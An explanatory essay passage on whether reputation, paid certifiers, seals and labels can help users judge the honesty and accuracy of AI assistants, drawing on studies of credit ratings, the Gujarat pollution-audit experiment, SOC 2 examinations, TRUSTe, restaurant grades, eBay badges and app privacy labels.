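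Evidence from ordinary products suggests that reputation has limited power even when failures are public. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses product recalls and stock prices to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value. In the same model, the market achieves only 26% of the welfare that would be possible if buyers could contract for quality directly.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 US users, is the best evidence on AI assistant brands. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of respondents and Google's Gemini for 25%. Respondents also named the three assistants they trusted most. Among people who knew of an assistant but didn't use it, the share who put it in their top three was 54% for ChatGPT, 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. Among Claude's users, the share was 76%.

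Zou, who works at the company Profound, concludes that smaller brands have to earn trust through use, whereas the largest ones already have it. Zou acknowledges that people may instead start using assistants they already trust. Even if use raises trust, it may not make that trust better informed. About 60% of respondents didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on their conversations, and they wouldn't learn this by using the assistant more.

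The survey suggests that users would pay for trustworthiness if they could recognize it. In hypothetical choices between plans, they valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month and a guarantee that no human would read their conversations at $11.20. If the translator paid her operator an extra $6.46 a month for unsponsored advice, the operator would have more to lose if it were caught taking the $50 referral fee. The chance of discovery needed to deter it would fall from 44% to 29%, still far higher than she could provide by herself.

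A dominant brand may also lose few users when it is caught cheating. Zou notes that an assistant's record of past conversations, preferences and files makes it hard to switch. If only a fifth of users left after discovering that an operator had cheated, the markup needed to keep it honest would be five times as high as if they all left.

### Room for newcomers

Newcomers do have some openings. About four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users but handled a third of coding tasks. Users can check much of an assistant's code by running it. Zou didn't test whether this explains Claude's success, but it fits the idea that a smaller brand can win users more easily where they can judge quality themselves, an advantage a new tax assistant would lack. All eight assistants in the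 survey were well-known brands, so the survey doesn't directly show how users judge small operators.

If users rely on familiar names, a few companies may dominate the market even when a newcomer offers a better service. Akerlof warned in 1970 that the institutions that protect buyers who can't judge quality can become too powerful. An unknown newcomer can sell at a loss until users trust it, but this favors operators with rich investors over those whose assistants give good tax advice.

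A new operator could also borrow an established company's reputation. In a model by Choi and Peitz, suppliers care which newcomers they sell to, because a newcomer's success or failure reflects on the supplier's own quality. A model developer could likewise allow only operators it had checked to advertise its name. To keep them honest afterward, it would need a way to penalize cheating. Klein and Leffler describe how restaurant chains and other franchisers can do this by owning the land on which a franchisee builds, so that a franchisee expelled for poor quality loses its investment. A tax company that can switch to another developer's model at short notice would lose much less if expelled. The developer may also sell its own assistant, in which case it would be vouching for its competitors.

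## Certifiers paid by the firms they judge

A certifier is a third party that inspects a seller and publishes a verdict, grade or seal. An independent certifier would have no assistant of its own to sell. It could read the tax assistant's system prompt, look for referral contracts, have an accountant grade a few hundred of the assistant's answers, and tell users what it found.

The translator would benefit from such an inspection, but she is unlikely to pay for it. If it costs $20,000 and the operator has 10,000 users, each user's share is only $2. But no single user will pay the whole bill, and once somebody has, everyone else can read the verdict for free. The operator can recover the cost by attracting more users, so it is the obvious customer. Companies likewise pay for their own audits and credit ratings, and websites pay for privacy seals such as TRUSTe.

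The certificate then becomes a credence good too. The translator can see it but not how carefully the certifier checked, and she may never learn whether the verdict was right.

### How much an honest certifier reveals

A certifier can disappoint buyers without lying, by withholding some of what it knows. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied certifiers that choose how much of what they learn to publish. A certifier without competitors does best to reveal only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

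Suppose four operators have each built a tax assistant that costs nothing more to run. A month's use is worth $12, $7, $2 and −$3 to a user, with the last value negative because that assistant's advice does more harm than good. Users can't tell the assistants apart, and they won't pay for one without a certificate because they assume the worst. Each operator has one user, and the certifier charges every client the same fee.

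| What the certifier publishes | Operators who pay | Fee | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate for everyone | 4 | $4.50 | $18 |
| A certificate for every assistant that does no harm | 3 | $7.00 | $21 |
| A certificate for those worth at least $7 | 2 | $9.50 | $19 |
| A certificate for the best one only | 1 | $12.00 | $12 |
| The exact value of each assistant | 2 | $7.00 | $14 |

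The second policy earns the most. With the harmful assistant excluded, the certified assistants are worth $7 on average, so users will pay $7 for one and operators will pay up to $7 for a certificate. A stricter standard would raise the fee but lose too many clients. Publishing exact values would earn less because a fee low enough for the operator of the $7 assistant would let the operator of the $12 assistant keep $5. Under the most profitable policy, users learn only that a certified assistant is not harmful, and they pay the same for the one worth $2 as for the one worth $12.

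Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer to publish the best assistant's exact value for $8. The assistant's operator could then charge users $12 and keep $4 after the fee, instead of nothing. The two assistants still with the first certifier would be worth only $4.50 on average, so the better one would have the same reason to leave.

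The example treats quality as fixed, but operators choose how good their assistants are. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers a reason to offer better goods, though not as good as they would offer if buyers could see quality. So even a certifier that cares only about profit can raise quality. But if the certificate shows only that an assistant passed, its operator has no reason to do better than the pass mark.

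### Shopping for the best verdict

In Lizzeri's model, certifiers keep to the disclosure rule they announce. If sellers can instead discard verdicts they don't like, adding certifiers can make the published verdicts less reliable, even when every certifier is honest.

Suppose each rater wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time, and the raters' errors are unrelated. A seller who consults n raters and publishes only the best result gets a bad product passed with probability

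1 − 0.8^n

The last column of the table assumes that half of all products are bad, that good ones always pass, and that every seller consults the same number of raters.

| Raters consulted | Chance that a bad product gets a pass | Share of passed products that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 26% |
| 4 | 59% | 37% |
| 10 | 89% | 47% |

With ten raters, a pass barely changes the chance that a product is bad, which was one half to begin with. The buyer sees one genuine pass from one honest rater in every row. An operator might get the same effect from a single certifier by retaking its test, because a language model often answers the same question differently the second time.

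If all the raters made the same mistakes, a firm would gain nothing by shopping among them, because a product that failed with one would fail with all. Shared mistakes made a second assistant less useful to the translator as a check on the first, but here they would protect her from firms that shop for a favorable rating.

Sellers of debt have shopped in this way. A credit rating agency grades a debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of the agency Moody's, as saying that banks paid only for the rating they wanted, and that a bank that disagreed with Moody's could adjust the numbers or try a competitor such as S&P.

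Skreta and Veldkamp argue that a system dating from the 1970s had not visibly inflated ratings earlier because the assets being rated were simpler then. Suppose three raters are honest and their scores are right on average. They might score a simple asset 69, 70 and 71, so a seller who publishes only the best score gains one point. They might score a complex asset 60, 70 and 80, in which case the seller gains ten.

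A tax assistant is probably closer to the complex asset, because two competent examiners could test it on different returns or disagree about whether a missed deduction is as bad as a false one.

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) drop the assumption that raters are honest. In their model, a rater may understate risk to attract business, issuers (the companies and banks that sell the debt) can choose to buy only the most favorable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In an earlier version, they found that raters inflate ratings more when there are more of these trusting investors, or when raters have less to lose from a damaged reputation. If booms bring in more trusting investors, ratings will be least reliable during booms, when investors are most confident.

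A false certificate is worth more when more users trust it. Suppose a certificate earns a careless operator an extra $10 a month from each user who believes it. If 10% of the operator's 10,000 users believe it, the certificate brings in $10,000 a month, and if half do, $50,000. Suppose also that the certifier can charge one month of that revenue for a false pass, but would lose future profits worth $400,000 if anyone exposed it. Selling the false pass is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 2.5% when 10% of users believe the certificate, or below 12.5% when half do. AI assistants may well have many trusting users, given the high initial trust that Jones and colleagues found.

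In the model by Bolton and colleagues, two competing raters serve investors worse than a single one, because issuers can shop between them. The apparent conflict with Lizzeri comes from different assumptions. Lizzeri's buyers draw the right conclusions from whatever a certifier publishes, whereas in the ratings model an issuer can discard a bad rating and some investors don't suspect that it existed.

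Bolton and colleagues propose that raters charge before they suggest a rating, and that the law require publication of every rating they produce. Both rules are needed because an issuer that pays upfront could still hire four raters and publish only one result. Mandatory publication would prevent this, but without upfront fees, a rater paid only for good ratings would still have a reason to give them. If buyers could see all four results in the earlier example, a bad product would have only a 0.16% chance of showing four passes.

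### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Investors originally bought credit ratings, but issuers have paid for them since the 1970s. This seemed to do little harm for a long time. Skreta and Veldkamp note that upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis, which would be unlikely if ratings had been inflated for decades.

The trouble appeared in products that were much harder to rate. A bank would combine thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments, with some claims absorbing losses before others. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, repackaged such claims. In 2007 and 2008, many of these products with AAA ratings collapsed.

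The agencies might honestly have underestimated how many borrowers could default together, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that they bent their ratings to please issuers. Two studies that compare raters with different incentives are more informative. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes both. In the first, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency, one that rated CDOs for clients and one that monitored them afterward. The monitoring team judged the CDOs more accurately, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Agency-wide ignorance can't explain that difference, although the monitoring team may have had newer information.

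In the second study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should produce a similar gap for every company. Investor-paid ratings aren't a perfect benchmark, however, since investors who already own a bond lose money when an agency downgrades it.

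Later reforms mostly left in place the system in which issuers pay the agencies that rate them. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. An agency's fee then no longer depended on giving a favorable rating, but the issuer still decided which agency to hire next time. The Dodd-Frank financial reform law restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated.

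The reform of company auditing was similar. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

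### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off those who filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

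Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other factories continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
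- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, while average pay stayed at 45,000.

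Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The first two rows of the table give the share of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented number to avoid attracting attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
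|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the colleges found. They apparently wrote down a safe number without measuring, even when an accurate reading would have suited the client better.

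Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when a backcheck would happen, so they might have run their filters only on audit days. This can't be the main explanation, because factories under the new rules had the same warning but a far smaller gap.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

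About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new rules than among those under the old ones. Water pollution fell more, by 0.30, while the estimated fall in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The overall estimate also depends partly on a few extreme polluters under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11.

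The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without backchecks leaves room for bribes. Backchecks help less if the factory still picks the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

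Gujarat's rule that a factory could use the same auditor for no more than three years in a row is also relevant to the American proposal to rotate auditors. The rule didn't prevent widespread false reporting, and a likely reason is that the factory also chose the next auditor.

Honest audits of AI assistants would need similar enforcement and repeat checks. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten, so a truthful report could be very expensive for a polluter. A truthful report on a tax assistant would matter only if someone acted on it. Accuracy should be fairly easy to recheck, since a second accountant can grade the same answers, but loyalty would be harder because an operator could remove a paid recommendation before the second examiner arrived.

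### Security reports in a few weeks

The certificate a software company is most likely to show its customers today is probably a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. Certified public accountants examine the company's systems and report on how well it protects the data it handles. The translator can't observe how well her invoices are protected, and she wouldn't normally get to read the report, because it is meant for business customers who know enough to interpret it.

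The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) describes how software vendors have changed this market. Dozens of them sell tools that collect the evidence for an examination, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most can't sign the report because they aren't accounting firms. Some refer clients to accounting firms, often small ones, in their own networks. An accountant quoted in the article says reports from some of these networks are identical except for the client's logo.

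This arrangement adds a second conflict of interest. The company that wants a clean report pays for the examination, and the vendor that promised one can also decide which accountants get future work. *SOC engagements*, in the Journal of Accountancy, warns accountants about contracts that let the vendor set the examination fee or deadline, clauses that forbid criticism of the vendor, and advertisements that promise a 100% pass rate.

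The accountants quoted in the February article work for firms that compete with the quick examiners, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The vendors reply that their tools make examinations cheaper and more efficient. This is plausible, because collecting evidence automatically replaces a lot of screenshots and spreadsheets, so a fast examination isn't necessarily a bad one.

Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, faces much more serious accusations. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, describes anonymous articles whose writer claimed to be a former client. The writer accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and of using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign firms. Delve's founders denied the accusations, saying the articles mixed fabricated claims with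 selected screenshots and data taken out of context. The Tech did not confirm the accusations. Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) also mentions allegations that Delve cut corners.

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It says it will act against members who turn out to have ignored professional standards, worked without a license or avoided peer review, in which other accountants check a firm's work.

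The affair reached LiteLLM, a company that other AI businesses rely on. It makes a gateway, which is software that passes an application's requests to different AI models. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 report and certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. In March 2026, LiteLLM's chief executive announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat both certifications with another vendor and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced that the recertification was complete.

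None of this proves that LiteLLM's earlier certificates were wrong. But a customer who saw only the names of the two certifications on the website could not tell whether the old or the new work was more careful. An operator that used the gateway would have had this problem, and the operator's users would not have known that the gateway existed.

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has responded by tightening peer review. In May 2026 it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 examination is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers may pick about five of its examinations and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests suggest that the firm copied them instead of examining each client.

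The method is sensible because invented results tend to look too much alike, as the Gujarat readings did. But the reviewers compare documents, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again, so a firm that invented different details for each client might escape detection. The client also still chooses the accountant, often on the vendor's advice.

### Why some paid certifiers stay strict

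Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, to test electrical goods and other products for safety. Its long survival is the best-known reason to doubt that a certificate must be unreliable if the seller pays for it.

Survival isn't conclusive evidence, because it shows that manufacturers still find the mark worth paying for, but not how often an unsafe product gets one. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers like this one typically publish a pass or a fail and keep the exact results confidential, as Lizzeri's theory predicts for a certifier with market power. A pass or a fail may also be all that someone buying a toaster wants to know.

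A certifier has a reputation to protect, and it can lose far more from one lie than it gains. Suppose it makes a profit of $10,000 a year from each of 200 clients, and one of them deserves to fail. Passing that client saves $10,000. If exposure would drive away all 200 clients for a year, the certifier would lose $2 million, so any chance of exposure above 0.5% is enough to deter it.

This protection disappears if one vendor refers all 200 clients and expects them all to pass. Failing the one bad client then also puts $2 million at risk, and the accountant may think the vendor's anger is much more likely than exposure.

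Reputation also didn't keep the credit rating agencies reliable, even though they had well-known names and many clients. They collected their fees years before the mortgage securities failed. Many countries gave credit ratings an official role in regulation, so issuers and investors couldn't easily stop using the ratings.

How failures are discovered and who bears the losses seem to matter more than reputation alone. The table compares the cases on both points, and its entries are judgments rather than measurements.

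| What the certifier judges | How a failure comes to light | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of an electrical appliance | A fire or a shock, which investigators can often trace | Owners, their insurers and, after a lawsuit, the maker |
| Risk of a mortgage security | Defaults, often years later | Investors |
| A factory's emissions | Someone measures them again | People who live nearby |
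| A company's data security | A breach, if anyone detects and reports it | The people whose data leaks, and sometimes the company |
| Accuracy of a tax assistant | A tax audit, for a few users | The user |

A manufacturer that expects lawsuits over fires has a reason to want a strict test, because it would rather find a faulty heater in the laboratory than after a customer has bought it. The test is useful to the manufacturer even if no customer ever sees the mark. An accountant in the Journal of Accountancy's February article says that software companies that really care about customers' data also value a proper security examination, since its findings help them improve. A company that only needs the report to win a contract does not have that reason to want a strict examination.

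Insurers can be even stricter customers. Fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories in its early years, and they had to pay for the damage when a dangerous product passed its tests. They also saw claims from thousands of buildings, so they could notice patterns that a single homeowner would miss.

The tax company has little of this pressure now. If it had to reimburse users for losses caused by bad advice, it would have a reason to pay for a strict examination rather than a quick one. Reimbursement would work better for penalties, which users learn about by letter from the tax authority, than for missed deductions, which they rarely notice.

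## Seals, labels and grades shown to consumers

A seal helps users find an honest assistant only if honest assistants are more likely to carry it than dishonest ones. Suppose 80 of 100 tax assistants are honest, and 40 of those 80 carry a seal, as do 15 of the 20 dishonest ones. A user who picks at random from the 55 sealed assistants has a 73% chance of getting an honest one, compared with 80% if she picks at random from all 100. Her chance is highest, at 89%, if she picks an assistant without the seal, because 40 of those 45 are honest.

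The general formula is Bayes' rule. If h is the share of sellers who are honest, a the chance that an honest one has the seal and b the chance that a dishonest one does, the share of sealed sellers who are honest is

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

This is greater than h only when a is greater than b. In the example, a is 50% and b is 75%. When the certifier checks very little, b can exceed a because dishonest operators may want the seal more. They need something to reassure strangers, whereas honest operators can rely partly on recommendations from satisfied users.

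### TRUSTe and BBBOnLine

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) applied this test to privacy seals across over 500,000 popular websites. TRUSTe, which issued the best-known seal, and its rival BBBOnLine both charged the sites they certified. Edelman compared their member lists with data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board he was on. SiteAdvisor's software automatically gave each site's forms a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

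| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Share untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal was more common on untrustworthy sites than on trustworthy ones. About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and also among sites that offered downloads or email sign-up, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

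One TRUSTe member, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known for installing itself without consent. Another, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and giving it a single email address led to 485 messages a week. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

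TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. This doesn't settle the question, since the applicants may have been worse than average to begin with. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This is fair, because TRUSTe's rules were about disclosing how a site used personal data, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. But users probably took the seal as a sign of decent behavior in general.

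TRUSTe added that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had both left the program. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Direct Revenue had held its certificate for at least eight months and Maxmoolah for more than 13, and that their practices had been bad all along.

In November 2014, TRUSTe settled charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it certifies companies.

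BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but with only three bad sites among 287, the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local chapter of the Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaint record, which made the process slow. It reported only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the program to new applicants. The Bureau also offered a reliability seal, which had some 50,000 members, and checked them less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy-seal members.

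### How a worthless seal survives

If users knew that a seal was worthless, they would ignore it, and websites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some users learn slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that hoped to avoid government regulation, and less trustworthy sites could later benefit from the reputation those members had given the seal.

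TRUSTe's membership got worse. By Edelman's measure, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of 319 a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 5.4% in the table is higher because it covers only members among the popular sites. Edelman had no measurements from the earlier years, so he calculated those figures by assuming that sites that behaved badly later had always done so.

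Slow learning by users protects a seal's reputation when its members get worse. Suppose 1% of members are bad in each of the seal's first five years and 10% in the sixth. A user who judges the seal by its average record over the six years would put the risk at 2.5%, a quarter of the current rate.

Other users may never learn whether a seal is reliable, and it takes few of them to make buying one profitable. TRUSTe charged at most $7,999 a year. At a margin of $12.75 a month, the translator's operator would recover that from 53 extra subscribers who each stayed for a year. The operator could check whether the seal was worth buying by showing it to a random half of visitors and comparing sign-ups. The translator's users have no similar way to check whether the seal is reliable. They will probably also learn more slowly than TRUSTe's users did, because junk mail arrives within days, whereas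 a missed deduction may never come to light.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous example of a label that worked. In November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a card with a letter grade after each hygiene inspection, and restaurants in cities that adopted the rule had to put it in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

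Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of restaurant grade cards. They estimate that the cards raised scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterward, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The most widely quoted finding was that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

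*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the last finding doesn't hold up. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak a few years before the county introduced the cards, and illness was already falling by then. Ho and colleagues found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not introduced grades. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties.

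Jin and Leslie (2019) reply that admissions did fall relative to central and northern California. They concede that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues looked for such a regional effect and found no statistically significant sign of one. The outbreak seems the better explanation, since it accounts for a decline that began before the cards.

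Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to argue that kitchens really had become cleaner, since scores might rise simply because inspectors became more lenient. The correction by Ho and colleagues weakens that argument too, so it is less certain how much cleaner the kitchens became. It remains likely that the cards changed where people ate, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. *Fudging the Nudge*, which analyzes over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also criticizes how grading works in practice, partly because inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently.

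### Badges on eBay

Sellers on eBay can earn a badge that appears beside their listings. In 2009, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a stricter one, "Top Rated Seller". To get it, a seller had to have very low ratings on less than 0.5% of transactions, or in fewer than two cases, and the same limits applied to disputes with buyers.

Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, found that the only group of existing sellers to change their behavior significantly were those who lost their badge, improved their service and won the new badge within three months. Sellers who lost the badge received lower prices relative to others. By a rough calculation, buyers gained about 2% from the change of badge.

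The stricter badge also attracted more very good new sellers, who could now stand out, and more very bad ones. The bad ones gained because many decent sellers no longer had a badge, so buyers thought better of unbadged sellers in general. A very strict seal for AI assistants could similarly help careless operators, because many decent operators would also lack it.

In 2016, eBay stopped using most buyer feedback to decide which sellers earned its badge, partly because buyers blamed sellers for things like courier strikes. It relied instead on records of late shipments and unresolved claims. Hui, Jin and Liu studied this redesign in *Designing Quality Certificates*. According to Sifat and Alam (2026), in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, sellers improved on the measures that counted and aimed to stay just above the cutoff. Buyers valued the badge more in markets where eBay's records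 matched their own experience more closely.

Badges could be especially useful to new AI operators. On eBay's British site, Elfenbein and coauthors found that the badge helped sellers most when they had short track records, the market was crowded and few competitors had a badge. But the 2016 redesign shifted sales toward larger sellers in some markets, so badges don't always favor newcomers.

### Privacy labels that developers write themselves

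Since 2020, Apple's app store has shown a short label saying what data each app collects. Google introduced a similar label in 2022. According to *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026), developers fill in the labels themselves, and nobody systematically checks Google's labels against what the apps do.

Developers have a reason to underreport data collection on privacy labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that an app loses demand when its label lists sensitive data. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) found that developers who had to add a label in order to update their app were more likely to declare that they collected nothing than those who added one voluntarily. This fits other evidence of underreporting, though part of the difference may be that the first group really did collect less.

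Many studies compare the label with the app's privacy policy. Khatun and Bello found at least one inconsistency in over 90% of 6,051 Android apps. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found conflicts in 53% of 7,770 games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. These figures don't measure how often developers lie, because developers write the policies too and often use the same one for several apps, so a policy may mention data that a particular app never handles. Khatun and Bello also counted a vague phrase like "we may share your information" as covering everything the app collects.

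Comparing the label with the app's behavior is a better test. Silva and colleagues cite a study that monitored nearly 5,000 Android apps as they ran and found that 81% misrepresented their practices. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) found 64 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset that sent out data their labels said they didn't collect.

Even an unreliable label can pass the Bayesian test. Suppose 40 of 100 apps collect no data and have a label that says so, and half of the other 60 have the same label falsely. The label is then accurate for 40 of the 70 apps that have it, or 57%. This makes it informative, since only 40% of all the apps collect no data, but a user who takes the label literally will be wrong 43% of the time.

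Such tests would be less useful for an AI assistant. They monitor what leaves the user's device, often data the user doesn't know is being sent. The translator uploads her invoices deliberately, and she cares about what happens after they reach the operator's server, where an outside tester can't watch.

Product labels are easier to police when someone can repeat the measurement. A competitor or regulator can measure a refrigerator's electricity use and compare it with the figure on the energy label. An organic label is harder to check because it describes how a farmer grew the food. The certifier has to inspect the farm as well as test the produce.

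### A "trustworthy AI" label

A label can also change people's trust when no assessment supports it. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested a "trustworthy AI" label they designed themselves. In the largest of their three experiments, 846 people, almost all in the UK, each rated two fictional AI systems. Some read about systems that judged job and university applications, others about systems that recommended music and television series. Half of the participants saw the label on the first system, and none saw it on the second.

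The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale. "Trust in ability" is the participants' belief that the system is competent and reliable.

| | Label on the first system | No label on either system |
|---|---|---|
| First system: trust in ability | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| First system: intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Second system: trust in ability | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Second system: intention to use it | 3.03 | 3.32 |

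The label raised trust in the labeled system and lowered trust in the unlabeled one. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music. In an earlier experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did.

None of these systems existed, so nobody had inspected them. The participants' response was reasonable, because the text beside the label told them that a panel of experts had verified the system. But a dishonest operator could print the same text and the same seven principles on its website. The experiment shows that people respond to the claim of an inspection, so a label can be commercially valuable whether or not anyone inspects the system.

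The loss of trust in unlabeled systems makes this more harmful. In the example with 100 tax assistants, it would steer users from the group that is 89% honest toward the group that is 73% honest. It would also pressure honest operators to buy a seal they knew was worthless, which would help the seal stay in use.

The drop may be smaller in real life. Each unlabeled system came with a statement that it had not received a certification label, and few companies would say this about their own systems. The study also measured only what participants said they would do.

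Other experiments have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they didn't. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) discusses a possible explanation, that a label helps only until a system seems trustworthy enough. In *The Impact of Labeling Automotive AI as "Trustworthy" or "Reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy had 478 people read guidelines that called AI in cars either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgments of particular situations, but it made the technology seem more benevolent and easier to use.

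### What the better labels have in common

The hygiene grades and eBay's badges differ from TRUSTe's seal and the app-store labels mainly in who checks the seller and what happens after a bad result.

| Label | Who checks | What happens after a bad result | Where customers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene grade | County inspectors, mostly at random times | The grade falls | Restaurant window |
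| eBay badge | eBay, from its records of sales and disputes | The seller loses the badge | Search results |
| TRUSTe seal | Mostly the site itself, plus users who complain | Almost never anything | Registration and checkout pages |
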